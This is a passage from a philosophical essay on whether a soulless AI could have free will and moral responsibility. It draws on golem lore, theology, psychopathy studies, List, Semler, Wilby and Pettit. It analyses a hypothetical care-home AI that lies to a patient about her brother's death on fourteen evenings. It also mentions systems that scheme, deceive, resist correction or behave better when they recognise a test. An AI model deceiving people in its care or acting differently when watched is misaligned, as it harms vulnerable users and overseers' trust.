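Aish says that something goes wrong in nearly every version of the golem story. Charles Rubin disagrees in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, published in The New Atlantis. He finds that medieval texts on golems contain little drama and that early modern ones very rarely raise the problem of control. He attributes the runaway golem largely to modern retellings, including a 1920 film by Paul Wegener and a 1921 play by H. Leivick. Most historians think that nineteenth-century German writers invented the link between Loew and a golem. The Chełm legend shows that the fear of a runaway golem is a few centuries old, but this fear was never central to Jewish thought.

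The stories also fit the argument badly. The golem of Chełm does not choose to grow, and the golem of Prague runs wild because its maker forgot his Friday routine. Both stories illustrate the danger of power without understanding, which does not require free will. In one version, the Prague golem has something like a motive, because it falls in love and turns violent when the woman rejects it. But its feelings cause the violence in that version, while according to the argument they should have restrained it.

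### Scholem and the computer at Rehovot

When Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, heard that the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot had finished a new computer, he suggested naming it Golem Aleph, Aleph being the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet. Chaim Pekeris, who had led the building of the institute's first computer, agreed if Scholem would come and explain the name. Scholem did so at the dedication on 17 June 1965.

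According to the National Library of Israel, Scholem compared the 22 Hebrew letters that brought the old golem to life with the new golem's two symbols, zero and one, and said that the old Kabbalists, the Jewish mystics, would have welcomed the simplification. He doubted that the golem of Prague could have corrected its mistakes, and he congratulated the new golem's makers because it seemed able to learn in some ways. *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, by Michael Rosen in Washington Examiner, quotes him as saying that a golem may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control". Scholem ended by asking the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

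Scholem was partly joking. In the same speech he complained that the institute had never funded his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic. He also did not describe a machine with free will. Charlotte Klein, reviewing his *The Messianic Idea in Judaism and Other Essays on Jewish Spirituality*, reports that for him both the golem and the computer could only carry out their masters' will. They lacked the divine spark, which gives people the power to think independently and to love. On this account the machine lacks both independence and love, but the danger argument needs a machine that has independence without love. Rosen, who takes the warning seriously, concludes that people should build machines for the good of the community and keep a way to switch them off.

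### Could a demon possess a machine?

Some Christians fear that an evil spirit might enter a machine that has no soul of its own. Chatbots have encouraged users to harm themselves, and some believers see this as more than a malfunction. The Union of Orthodox Journalists replies in *Spiritual world and AI* that a demon cannot possess a program, because possession requires a vessel with free will. It blames the dangerous advice on training data about self-harm and on developers' external restrictions, which often fail.

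An awkward consequence of this reply is that if possession requires free will, the freely choosing machine of the first step would be the first machine a demon could possess. UOJ concedes that genuine self-awareness in AI would change the question, but it considers this very unlikely and says that only a bearer of spirit can have true consciousness.

The free will requirement is also hard to reconcile with the Gospels. In Mark's account, demons leave a man and enter about two thousand pigs, which rush down a slope and drown. Pigs do not have free will in the human sense. UOJ also says that AI is not a living being, so it could reply that pigs are at least alive, but that would make life the requirement instead of free will.

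In *The Artificial Intelligence Demon*, the Catholic priest Mike Driscoll (2026) considers demons using AI rather than possessing it, so his argument doesn't require AI to have free will. He holds that demons can move objects and interfere with physical processes, as when they move the pointer on a Ouija board. A demon could therefore in principle use AI to lead someone astray, but he thinks God rarely permits such things and sees no more reason to fear this than demonic control of electricity. The demon would then be responsible for the wrong, just as a human user would be on the tool view.

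The Spanish exorcist José Antonio Fortea says that believers must consider it impossible for science to create true rationality, according to Ken on Threats' *Theologian Says AI Does Not Have Human Reason, Despite Fears*. On his view, the question of whether a machine with free will but no soul is dangerous would not arise.

### Psychopathy

Psychologists can test the second step, that feelings such as guilt and empathy are what hold free beings back, by studying psychopaths. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. No one in this debate suggests that psychopaths have no souls, but they have little guilt or empathy, and nobody can study a free being without a soul.

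Some people who don't believe in souls also make the comparison. The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that engineers are now building sociopathic machines and that conscious AI would be safer, according to PRISM's summary of an interview with him. He wants machines that model their own minds and other people's, so that they cooperate instead of merely complying. Futurism quotes his warning from 2023 that a sociopathic machine making consequential decisions "would be powerfully dangerous".

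*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) tested whether people with so little guilt can tell right from wrong. It compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. Each group thought it worse to do the harm by physical contact than from a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched everyone else's.

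In another experiment, reported in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone for the greater good in each of ten moral dilemmas, and whether they would do it. They also filled in a questionnaire that measures psychopathic traits. Students with higher scores were more likely to say that they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Traits related to lack of feeling best predicted this.

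This roughly fits the danger argument's prediction of a chooser who shares our judgements but is less bound by them. But the participants were students imagining what they would do, and sacrificing one person to save several is not clearly evil, since many utilitarians would call it a duty.

The evidence on whether psychopaths understand moral rules is mixed. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study by James Blair, in which psychiatric patients with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder struggled to tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. A later study tested 109 prisoners in a format that made it harder to give answers just to look good, and their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they drew the distinction. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a meta-analysis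 found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports that people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral norms, while results on their sensitivity to consequences are mixed. Most psychopaths therefore seem to know moral rules well enough but give them less weight.

Psychopaths differ from other people more in behaviour than in moral judgement. Hemphill, Hare and Wong, in *Psychopathy and recidivism* (1998), reviewed studies of released offenders and found that within a year psychopathic offenders were about three times as likely as others to reoffend, and about four times as likely to reoffend violently. However, the usual checklist for psychopathy counts past offences, so lack of guilt explains only part of the difference.

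The evidence supports a modest version of the second step, that guilt and empathy make harm less likely, but the implications for machines are much less clear. Psychopaths are impulsive and self-centred as well as lacking guilt, whereas a machine might lack guilt and also lack greed, boredom and spite. Moor makes a similar point when he suggests that engineers might build robots without temptations. Such robots would have less need of a conscience. The best reply is the paperclip machine, which would be dangerous even without vices, because almost any goal gives a powerful system a motive to harm people who stand in its way if it puts no value on them.

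### Can anything choose freely without a soul?

Followers of Aquinas think the machine in the argument could not exist, because without a spiritual soul it would have no intellect and so no free choice. It would also have no conscience, which for Aquinas is the intellect applying its knowledge of good and evil to a particular act. On this view, every free being has a conscience, though it can ignore it.

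This objection has Jewish versions. The eighteenth-century *Sefer HaBrit*, which Navon quotes, attributes both free choice and the ability to tell reprehensible acts from proper ones to the "intellectual soul". In *What Would Be Different Without a Soul / Free Will*, someone asked the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham whether a man's decisions would become less moral if his soul evaporated. Abraham answered that good and evil apply only to a being that has choice, and that without a soul we would be machines. On this view, the man would no longer make choices, so he would not become wicked.

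According to Aquinas, angels are free and powerful but have no souls, and some of them became evil. A defender of the view that free will without a soul is dangerous might cite these fallen angels as examples, but the good angels have no souls either, so the lack of a soul cannot be what made the others fall.

The defender would do better to give up the claim about free will. A machine could follow goals that nobody chose for it, and resist correction, without being free in Aquinas's sense. The Thomist objection doesn't apply to such a machine, and its lack of freedom would not make the harm it did to people any less. But this changes the conclusion, because the machine would then be dangerous in the way the golem of Chełm was, and calling its actions evil would add nothing to what a believer in the neutral category could already say.

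### People with souls

Most of the great crimes of history were committed by people who, on any religious account, had souls. Brown (2025), in *Would consciousness make an AI behave well?*, makes a related point about consciousness, observing that people routinely use conscious beings as means to an end and sometimes enjoy inflicting pain. "We all have a little monster inside," he writes. At a symposium he attended, everyone assumed that a conscious machine would have a different moral status, though he was fairly sure that some of them ate meat. He also can't imagine a government deliberately building a machine that would refuse an order to kill.

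The defender can reply that a restraint is worth having even if it sometimes fails. The research on psychopathy suggests that guilt and empathy reduce harm on average. A human tyrant also needs thousands of helpers, some of whom may refuse out of conscience, whereas a machine could do their work itself.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that souls make no difference. It works less well for people whose consciences led them to do harm, such as judges who burned heretics because they believed God required it. A machine with an active conscience and mistaken beliefs could be more dangerous than one that did not care, because it would persist even when its task required sacrifice. So the argument works only if the conscience judges correctly, which having a soul does not guarantee.

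### Restraint by training

The third objection is that restraint might come from training. Developers already train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a system that reliably avoids harm may be safe whether or not it has a soul. The Trillis' own remedy supports this objection. Stevens reports that they want AI to learn from material that treats innocent people as infinitely valuable, and want developers to add fixed limits on what it can do. They also suggest testing a system by asking what it would do if it took its mission to the extreme. If such measures can work, a machine without a soul can have effective restraints.

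Defenders of the argument can answer that these restraints are not the machine's own. A trained system may behave well only in the kinds of situation its trainers thought of, much as a psychopath may behave well while on parole. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, the theologian Peters (2025) discusses the engineers' distinction between giving a system the right reward and getting it to aim at the right thing, even in new situations. A system that fails in the second way might scheme and deceive. Peters asks whether a system that did adopt human values would show a kind of moral behaviour. He leans towards the view that virtue needs a self, and doubts that machines of current design will have one.

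Contrary to this argument, a machine without a soul could have an inner reason not to harm people. If training gives it a stable aversion to harming them, one that shapes its choices when nobody is checking, that aversion functions as a conscience, even if the machine feels no guilt. Researchers would have to test whether training produces such an aversion or only the appearance of one. The fear that it produces only the appearance is reasonable, and secular engineers share it. That fear is a reason to be careful with powerful machines, but it does not show that only a soul could make them safe.

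### Fourteen evenings in the care home

The repeated lying is the part of the care-home case that the danger argument fits best. A nurse might have told the woman, out of pity, that her brother was recovering. But the next evening the nurse would have had to face the woman and say it again, knowing that the funeral was coming. Many nurses would have found this harder each time, and some would have told her the truth in time for her to attend. The machine gave its answer on fourteen evenings, and presumably the last lie was no harder for it than the first.

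The view fits other parts of the case less well. The machine's makers gave it the aim of keeping patients calm, so it did not choose its own ends. A conscience also might not have prevented the first lie, because many decent people think it right to lie to someone frail about a death.

Someone who fears beings that have free will but no soul would probably tell the home to switch the machine off, as Loew stopped his golem by tearing the name from its mouth. They would find it harder to say whether the machine was guilty. If it chose freely and knew that lying to the patient was wrong, it seems to deserve blame, and courts usually treat psychopathic offenders the same way. But then a being without a soul can do wrong in the full sense, which many of the same people deny. If it could not choose, it did no evil, and only the people around it can be at fault. Either way, they have more reason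 than most to blame the home, because it left the patient alone every evening with something they think nobody should trust.

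## The view that moral agency needs no soul

If a being could choose freely and knew that lying was wrong, it would seem to deserve blame for a lie whether or not it had a soul. Defenders of the functional view accept this because they judge a being by what it can do rather than what it is made of. They can grant that people have souls, but they argue that nobody considers the soul when deciding whom to blame. Managers who investigate a nurse for deceiving a patient ask what she knew, what else she could have done and whether she was in her right mind. If the answers were the same for a machine, defenders would see no reason to treat it differently.

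### Free will as an ordinary ability

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, sets out in *Can AI systems have free will?* what a machine would need in order to choose freely. He begins with how courts treat people. A judge who holds a woman to a contract doesn't ask whether she can override the laws of nature, or whether she chose the upbringing that formed her character. The judge only needs to know that she was not sleepwalking, drunk or acting under a compulsion when she signed. List thinks three conditions explain these distinctions:

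1. **Intentional agency.** The being pursues goals, guided by states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities.** More than one course of action is open to it.
3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A being has free will if and only if it meets all three conditions. List defines belief and desire without mentioning feelings. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how the agent is trying to make them.

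List borrows a method from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett to find out whether something has beliefs and desires. When we see a neighbour pick up an umbrella, we assume that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and contrasted it with the physical stance, which explains a thing by its parts and the laws that govern them. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict well and often from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this definition depends too much on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself.

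The intentional stance works well on the care-home machine. If we assume that it believes the patient's brother is dead and wants to keep her calm, we can explain its lie and predict others. For example, it would probably invent a reason if she asked why he had not phoned. A sceptic will say that the machine has no beliefs and only produces words that are statistically likely to follow other words. List replies that a system trained to predict text may still develop internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict. Whether a given system has done so is largely a matter for experiment. The machine gave the same answer on fourteen evenings, which suggests a stable state of some kind. The evidence would be stronger if it had also taken the brother off the list of expected visitors while telling his sister that he was getting well.

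### Could the machine have told her the truth?

It seems the machine could have told the woman that her brother was dead, called a nurse, or said that it could not discuss the matter. List argues that anyone who explains its answer as a choice has to assume it had such options. Likewise, political scientists who explain why people voted for one party assume that those voters could have voted for another.

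Some philosophers think that free will doesn't require options. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and allegedly said that he could do no other. We still regard his refusal as a free choice. List disagrees with Dennett's reading and thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

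List's insistence on options makes determinism a harder problem for him. If the state of the computer and the woman's question together settle what the machine will say, it never seems to face a real choice. List answers by distinguishing between describing a system in fine detail and describing it as an agent. Suppose that, described as an agent, the machine believes the brother is dead, wants the woman calm, and gives some weight to honesty. Many arrangements of electrical charges in the chips would put it in that state. One arrangement, A, can lead only to the lie, and another, B, only to the truth, but given only the machine's state as an agent, both are possible. So a system can be deterministic at the level of its chips and still have open options as an agent, and List holds that only the options at the level of agency matter for free will.

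A critic will point out that the chips were already in arrangement A. The words "a shuffled pack" fit any order of the cards, but once the pack is shuffled the top card is fixed, so it would be strange to say that any card could still turn up. List can answer that "shuffled" merely leaves out a fact we would like to know. He thinks that describing an agent in terms of its beliefs and options, by contrast, gives the best explanation of what it does, so the options are as real as anything else in a good explanation.

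This will not satisfy someone who accepts van Inwagen's argument that determinism leaves nothing up to us. But the same argument applies to the nurse if her brain works deterministically. Only someone who thinks she has something more, such as a soul that keeps her choice open, can use this objection to distinguish her from the machine. List mentions a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60 per cent called themselves compatibilists, so most of them would not think determinism alone rules out free will in the nurse or the machine.

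### What made the difference

List's condition of causal control is the easiest to test. He says that a mental state is the difference-making cause of an act if two statements are true:

1. If the agent had lacked the mental state, it would not have done the act.
2. If the agent had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would still have done the act.

Suppose List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. He would not have raised it without that intention, and with the intention he would have raised it even if he had been sitting in another chair. The exact state of his neurons was not necessary in the same way, because he would still have voted yes if a few of them had fired differently. The intention therefore explains the act better than the neural details do.

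Engineers could test both statements on the care-home machine. They could remove its aim of keeping patients calm and see whether it told the truth. They could also keep the aim, change the patient, the hour or the wording of the question, and see whether it still answered falsely. If it told the truth in the first test and answered falsely in the second, its aim made the difference. But the machine might say "recovering" whenever "brother" and "hospital" appeared together, because those words often appear near "recovering" in the text it learned from. Then it would have given the same answer without the aim, and by List's standard it had no control over what it said. A real family would need someone to run these tests before they could say that the machine had lied.

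Passing the tests would show that the machine freely chose to lie, but not that it was to blame. List stresses that responsibility requires both free will and moral cognition, the capacity to think in moral terms.

### Thermostats and chess computers

The most common objection to this view is that it sets too low a standard for agency. By that standard, even Augros's thermostat "believes" that the room is cold, "wants" it warmer and "chooses" to turn on the heating, and if the thermostat has free will, then having free will means very little.

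List replies that we should credit something with free will only when treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternative. A thermostat is a simple switch, and we lose nothing by describing it as one. He says the same of a chess computer, because we can describe it as a rule that assigns one move to each position.

The chess computer is a less convincing example. The rule exists, but nobody could work it out by hand during a game, and Dennett himself used chess programs to show why people need the intentional stance. A player who wants to beat one has to think about what it is trying to do. List also says that we can credit a system with free will when it is so complex that other explanations become practically infeasible. This seems to make the machine's freedom depend on our limitations. If so, the care-home machine might gradually lose its free will as engineers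 became better at explaining it from its code.

List has a good answer to this, which is that even a perfect account of the chips would not replace the explanation in terms of aims. The machine would have lied in any of a huge number of chip states, as long as it wanted her calm and gave this more weight than honesty. An engineer who cited the exact state would therefore give a true but worse explanation. List also allows that free will comes in degrees, so he could grant the chess computer a little. That would not weaken his position, because a chess computer has no moral thoughts and nobody could blame it for a move.

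### Moral thought without feeling

List says little about what moral cognition involves, but Jen Semler gives a more detailed account. She imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except consciousness. She argues that the robot could have all the abilities that moral agency needs, which she lists as action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

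Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and these often involve no feeling. One of Semler's characters believes that Switzerland is a country. She relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. Another wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and she need not feel any craving for it.

Moral concepts seem harder for a robot to acquire, because someone who has never felt pain seems to lack something essential to the concept of pain. Semler answers that we have two concepts of pain. We get one from feeling pain ourselves and use the other when someone else is hurt. The second includes knowing that the person wants the pain to stop, that causing it is bad, and that it will affect how the person acts. She thinks a robot with only this second concept would know enough to recognise its obligations.

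To respond to moral reasons, a robot must notice the facts that matter, count them for or against an act, and change its decision accordingly. In Semler's view, none of these steps requires conscious experience. Semler gives the example of a man choosing between two ways home, the shorter of which would injure a bystander. He has to notice this, treat it as a reason against the shorter way, and take the longer one. People can have one of these abilities without another. Someone may know that it is wrong to cause pain but be poor at recognising pain in people's faces.

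Understanding why an act is wrong requires more than obeying a rulebook. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give it in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. This would be a useful test for the care-home machine. If it said that it should not have told the woman her brother was recovering, but accepted giving her a false date for the funeral, it would have learned to say that the first lie was wrong without understanding why.

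Véliz would object that a moral agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain to build on. Semler doubts that we understand others by extending our own experience. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression, and a depressed person might resent the suggestion that it is. We also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though nobody can imagine how its suffering feels.

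The octopus example is weaker than it seems because, although we cannot imagine an octopus's particular suffering, we know from our own lives that suffering is bad, and Véliz requires only this minimal acquaintance. Semler concedes that nothing that exists now has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She concludes that her opponents must at least explain why feeling is necessary. They could reply that she has just as much to explain, since every known moral agent is conscious.

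### Acting from a principle

A machine might have all these abilities and still behave well only because doing so suits its makers' purposes. Kant distinguished between acting from duty and merely acting in line with it, and this distinction seems to concern what goes on inside a person. In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar argue that a being that feels nothing could act from a principle.

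One argument for this view starts from the work of the American political philosopher John Rawls. He held that people count as free and equal citizens because they have two moral powers: a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes their own lives go well. Rawls wanted citizens of every faith and none to be able to accept this account, so he avoided disputed doctrines about the mind or the soul.

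Rawls requires citizens to act from the principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain this requirement by his worry about people who cooperate on fair terms while it benefits them and stop as soon as the balance of power changes. On their reading, someone acts from a principle if she would keep to it even when breaking it would serve her interests. Researchers could check this more easily in a machine than in a person. They could place the machine in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it respected the same principle both times. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that the machine might recognise the test and behave better than usual.

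By this standard, a care-home machine acts from honesty, rather than merely complying, if it tells patients the truth even when lying would be easier and no staff are reading its logs. But reliability alone cannot be enough, because Moor's honest cash machine is reliable too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can answer that a sense of justice also includes understanding the principles and applying them to new cases, which a cash machine cannot do.

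They do not think any present system has the two moral powers, or that these will appear by themselves as systems improve, so engineers would probably have to build them in. Their conclusion is mainly about what people would owe such a machine, and it helps less in deciding whether the machine could be blamed. Rawls offered his account of citizenship for people who disagree about religion, so a Catholic could accept the machine as a fellow citizen for political purposes and still deny that it could sin.

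### Resentment, remorse and the care-home machine

Semler admits that her argument will not persuade people who put emotion at the centre of responsibility, such as the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. But in *Sinful AI*, an essay for the journal *Critical Muslim*, Wilby (2023) uses Strawson's theory to argue that people could hold a machine responsible.

Strawson wrote about what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. If someone shoves you in the back out of ill will, you resent it. If your resentment is justified, he ought to feel remorse, and if his remorse is sincere, you have a reason to forgive him. For Strawson, to be responsible is to be someone it is appropriate to blame within this practice of resentment, remorse and forgiveness. Most philosophers assume instead that we first establish that a person is responsible and then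 blame him.

Determinism makes no difference to the practice of blaming and answering blame. A shove expresses ill will whatever caused the ill will, and you resent it just as much if determinism is true. Wilby infers that responsibility requires neither libertarian free will nor anything supernatural. A machine would be responsible to the extent that it could take part in the practice.

When we stop blaming someone, we do so for particular reasons. If a friend misses an appointment because his train was late, we excuse him but still regard him as someone we could blame. If he is suffering from a severe delusion, we stop resenting him and start thinking about treatment. Strawson called this second response the objective attitude. Wilby thinks it is the right attitude to a machine that is only a tool, which people should manage, control and repair. He imagines a fully autonomous machine at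 the other extreme and a hybrid or minimal agent in between, which might, for instance, work out how to reach a goal but need people to set the goal.

To say how far a hybrid is responsible, he turns to the American philosopher David Shoemaker, who divides responsibility into three kinds:

- **Attributability.** The act reflects what the agent deeply cares about, sometimes called its "deep self".
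- **Answerability.** The agent chose the act after weighing alternatives, or we can at least regard it that way, so we can ask for its reasons.
- **Accountability.** Resentment or gratitude is a fitting response, because the act shows how much regard the agent has for others.

A child who carefully plans to take her brother's toy may be responsible in the first two ways but not yet accountable, because she cannot regard other people the way an adult should.

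Wilby gives two different verdicts on hybrid machines. He first says that a machine without goals of its own could be answerable and accountable, though its acts would not be attributable to it. Later he says that a self-driving car that swerves onto the pavement could be answerable but need not be accountable, because swerving was not part of its deep self. The first verdict fits his definitions better, because they link the deep self to attributability.

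The care-home machine is answerable for its lie if it weighed the woman's distress against her claim to the truth. Her family could then ask why it did not call a nurse. The lie is attributable to the machine only if the machine cares about keeping patients calm, rather than merely being set to do so. Accountability is hardest to show, because resentment would be fitting only if the lie expressed too little regard for the woman, and it is unclear whether the machine has regard for anyone.

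### When Wilby would call a machine evil

A child's lack of sympathy is a reason to blame her less, but few people think the same of a sociopath who tortures someone. Wilby explains the difference by how much sympathy an act requires. Helping a very sensitive person through a crisis takes unusual sympathy, and someone who lacks it is not to blame for helping badly. Seeing that torture is wrong takes almost no sympathy, so even a sociopath is to blame for torturing someone.

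Wilby applies the same reasoning to hybrid machines. A machine that deliberates well but has weak empathy would have an excuse for small failures of kindness but not for an atrocity, which it would be more likely to commit. Wilby concludes that such a machine could be evil in the full moral sense. He thinks remorse and forgiveness make reconciliation possible after ordinary wrongs but not after extreme ones. He expects less evil from fully autonomous machines because they would share more of our moral life. He recommends that engineers give machines the capacity for remorse and for making amends, and warns of trouble if they don't.

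On Wilby's reasoning, a care home machine with weak empathy might have an excuse for the first lie, because knowing how to tell a frail woman that her brother has died takes a good deal of sympathy, and many people would get it wrong. It would have no excuse if it kept her quiet by withholding medicine she needed to stay alive.

Wilby's confidence in fully autonomous machines is hard to share, because human tyrants are autonomous, and many have understood the people around them very well, which helped them do more harm. His argument about hybrids also assumes that the machine has some empathy, however weak. Semler distinguishes representing what another person feels, which a machine might do without consciousness, from sharing the feeling, which it could not. By empathy, Wilby means sharing the feeling. If present machines have none of this empathy, his argument doesn't show that they could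 be evil, and they may be closer to the tools he thinks we should only manage.

### Companies that do wrong

We already blame some things that have no soul of their own, such as companies. In *Responsibility incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit recalls the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in March 1987, in which nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts could not identify any individual whose fault was serious enough to justify a punishment that seemed to match the disaster.

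Pettit thinks the company itself could be responsible. In *Responsibility Incorporated* he gives three conditions for holding any agent responsible. The agent must face a significant choice, be able to recognise the relative value of its options, and be able to choose on that basis. He argues that organised groups routinely meet all three, even when their members have good excuses. A sailor might say that nobody told him to make a check, and a manager that nobody reported a problem. The company that set up such a system cannot offer either excuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* reports that the philosopher Joel Feinberg described four ways a group can be liable. The one in which the group is at fault independently of its members has been debated much more than the others.

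List and Pettit have argued that some groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that need not match those of their members. Suppose, for example, that three managers at the care home must decide whether the machine may answer patients' questions about their relatives. They agree that it should do so only if it is reliable, patients want it to, and the staff are too busy to answer.

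| | Is it reliable? | Do patients want it? | Are staff too busy? | Should it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every manager opposes the plan to let the machine answer such questions. But if the managers vote on each reason separately and the home acts on the results, it will adopt the plan, because each reason wins by two votes to one. The home then does something no manager thinks is right, for reasons it has accepted as a group. An investigator could not explain the decision without describing how the home itself had reasoned.

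List concludes that suitably organised companies meet his three conditions for free will, and that an AI system might too. Economists already explain firms as agents that choose between options in pursuit of profit. List says companies differ from machines in running on social rather than electronic hardware. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable agents, which means roughly that others can reason with them and hold them to what they say. Being able to talk isn't enough to make the care-home machine conversable. If it promised one evening to find out how the woman's brother was, and had no record of the promise the next evening, nobody could hold it to its word.

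### The people inside the company

A critic will say that companies are a bad model for machines because they are full of people. The ferry company could recognise a danger only if someone who worked there did. Every "yes" in the table came from a manager who could think and could feel ashamed if the plan went wrong. Semler accepts that someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness could make this point, so she does not rest her argument on companies. Some philosophers also doubt that a large company is an agent, and think that at most a small group within it, such as the board, can be one.

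List might answer with Dennett's remark that each human being is an assemblage of about a hundred trillion mindless cells. If mindless parts can make up a responsible person, then having mindless parts doesn't rule out a machine's being responsible. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a whole can never do what its parts cannot. But it doesn't support the comparison with companies, because a company's ability to tell right from wrong comes from the people in it, who already have that ability. A machine also gets its moral ideas from text that people wrote, but those people don't take part in its decisions as employees take part in a company's.

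A religious critic can make the same point by saying that every manager has a soul, even if the company does not. The example of companies therefore shows that we can reasonably blame something that has no soul of its own, but not that there could be a moral agent with no souls anywhere in it. To show the latter, defenders of the functional view have to rely on List's account of choice and Semler's account of moral understanding.

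### Can blame make sense if nothing feels it?

Suppose the machine meets every condition that List and Semler set but has no experiences, and the woman's son shouts at it for an hour. Himma would say that the shouting is pointless because the machine cannot feel shame.

Semler distinguishes two kinds of praise. Sometimes we praise people to make them happy, which would be out of place with a machine that cannot be happy. We can also judge that someone deserves credit for doing the right thing for the right reason, and that does not depend on how she feels when she hears it. The same distinction applies to blame. The son may be foolish to shout, but he can still be right that the machine knew the truth, had reason to tell it and chose to lie.

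King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, also conclude that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. They accept that someone who knows she is doing unjustified harm seems more blameworthy than someone who does the same harm without knowing it. The machine was not unaware of the death in the most obvious sense, since it had the news and used it to decide what to say. Semler calls such information access conscious, meaning that a system can use it in memory and reasoning, and distinguishes this from there being something it is like to have it.

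The son's complaint could also be useful. Semler imagines a being without feelings that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. Unlike a river that had flooded the home, a machine that understood the complaint could admit that the woman was entitled to the truth, tell the staff which other patients it had deceived, and answer differently the next time someone asked about a death.

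But the machine could not feel remorse, and in Strawson's account remorse gives the victim a reason to forgive. This is a problem for Wilby in particular, because he thinks the loss of any path to reconciliation is characteristic of evil. If an unfeeling machine were a full member of the practice, even its smallest lie would leave no such path, and it would be absurd to call every small lie evil. Wilby would do better to deny that such a machine is a full member, which would bring him close to Himma, at least about accountability.

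List and Semler can avoid this problem because they do not define responsibility in terms of our emotions. They can hold that the machine itself did wrong by lying and owes the family an explanation and whatever repair it can provide, while leaving open whether punishing it makes sense. Someone who thinks a wrongdoer must be able to deserve suffering will say this is not blame in the full sense. The family could get a true account of what happened and why it was wrong, and a machine that no longer lied, but they could never get an apology that the machine meant as a sorry nurse would.

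## Religious views on which a machine could become a moral agent

Defenders of the functional view set the soul aside, but a believer can think a machine might one day be guilty of a lie without doing so. The Jewish philosopher Mois Navon allows that a future machine might have a human-level soul. Some Christians think God could give a machine a soul, and others think people have no separate soul, so lacking one would not rule a machine out. Muslims believe in accountable beings that are not human, and Buddhists have never based right and wrong on a soul.

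Hardly any of these thinkers believe that an existing machine can sin. Their scriptures don't mention computers, so believers have had to infer whether a machine could be a moral agent, whichever answer they reach.

### Turing's elephant

When Turing (1950) proposed his test for machine intelligence, he first answered what he called the theological objection. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to any animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think.

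Turing could not accept any part of this, but he tried to reply in theological terms. Believers admit that God cannot make one equal to two, but Turing wrote that God is surely free to give a soul to an elephant if he sees fit. God would probably do so only if a mutation also gave the elephant a better brain to serve the soul's needs. Turing thought the same argument worked for machines and only seemed different because it was harder to "swallow". He added that engineers would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents do when they have children, since in both cases people only provide somewhere for the soul to live.

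The argument is about thinking, but it extends easily to moral agency. If a soul brings understanding and free choice with it, a machine with a soul could do wrong. *Pygmalion Rising*, an opinion piece in the Catholic newspaper The Remnant, presents this conclusion, but only as an argument someone might make. In its example, the Holy Spirit gives a soul to a program, which would then be a free creature, a child of Adam and subject to original sin. An obvious objection is that Christians have usually explained original sin by descent from Adam, and a program has no parents.

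Turing's reply to the theological objection shows at most that God could give a machine a soul. It gives no reason to think that God has done so, and a manufacturer could not find out by checking the design. Turing called the reply "mere speculation" and said theological arguments did not impress him much. In *God, souls, and Turing*, Bringsjord (2010) defends the objection and complains that Turing dealt with it too quickly.

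### Which bodies can have a soul?

Followers of Aquinas think Turing misunderstood what a soul is. He writes as if it were a separate thing that God could put into any suitable object. For Aquinas, the soul is the form of a living body, so the body has to be of the right kind. *Philosophical Anthropology*, a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, states the general principle that each soul has its own proper matter. On this view, putting a rational soul into a computer may be as impossible, even for God, as making one equal to two.

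Aquinas explains which bodies are suitable in *Question 76* of the *Summa Theologiae*. Angels know truths by nature, but the human intellect is the lowest kind and must gather its knowledge through the senses. It therefore needs a body that can sense. All the other senses depend on touch, and an organ of touch must be midway between hot and cold, and between wet and dry, to perceive them.

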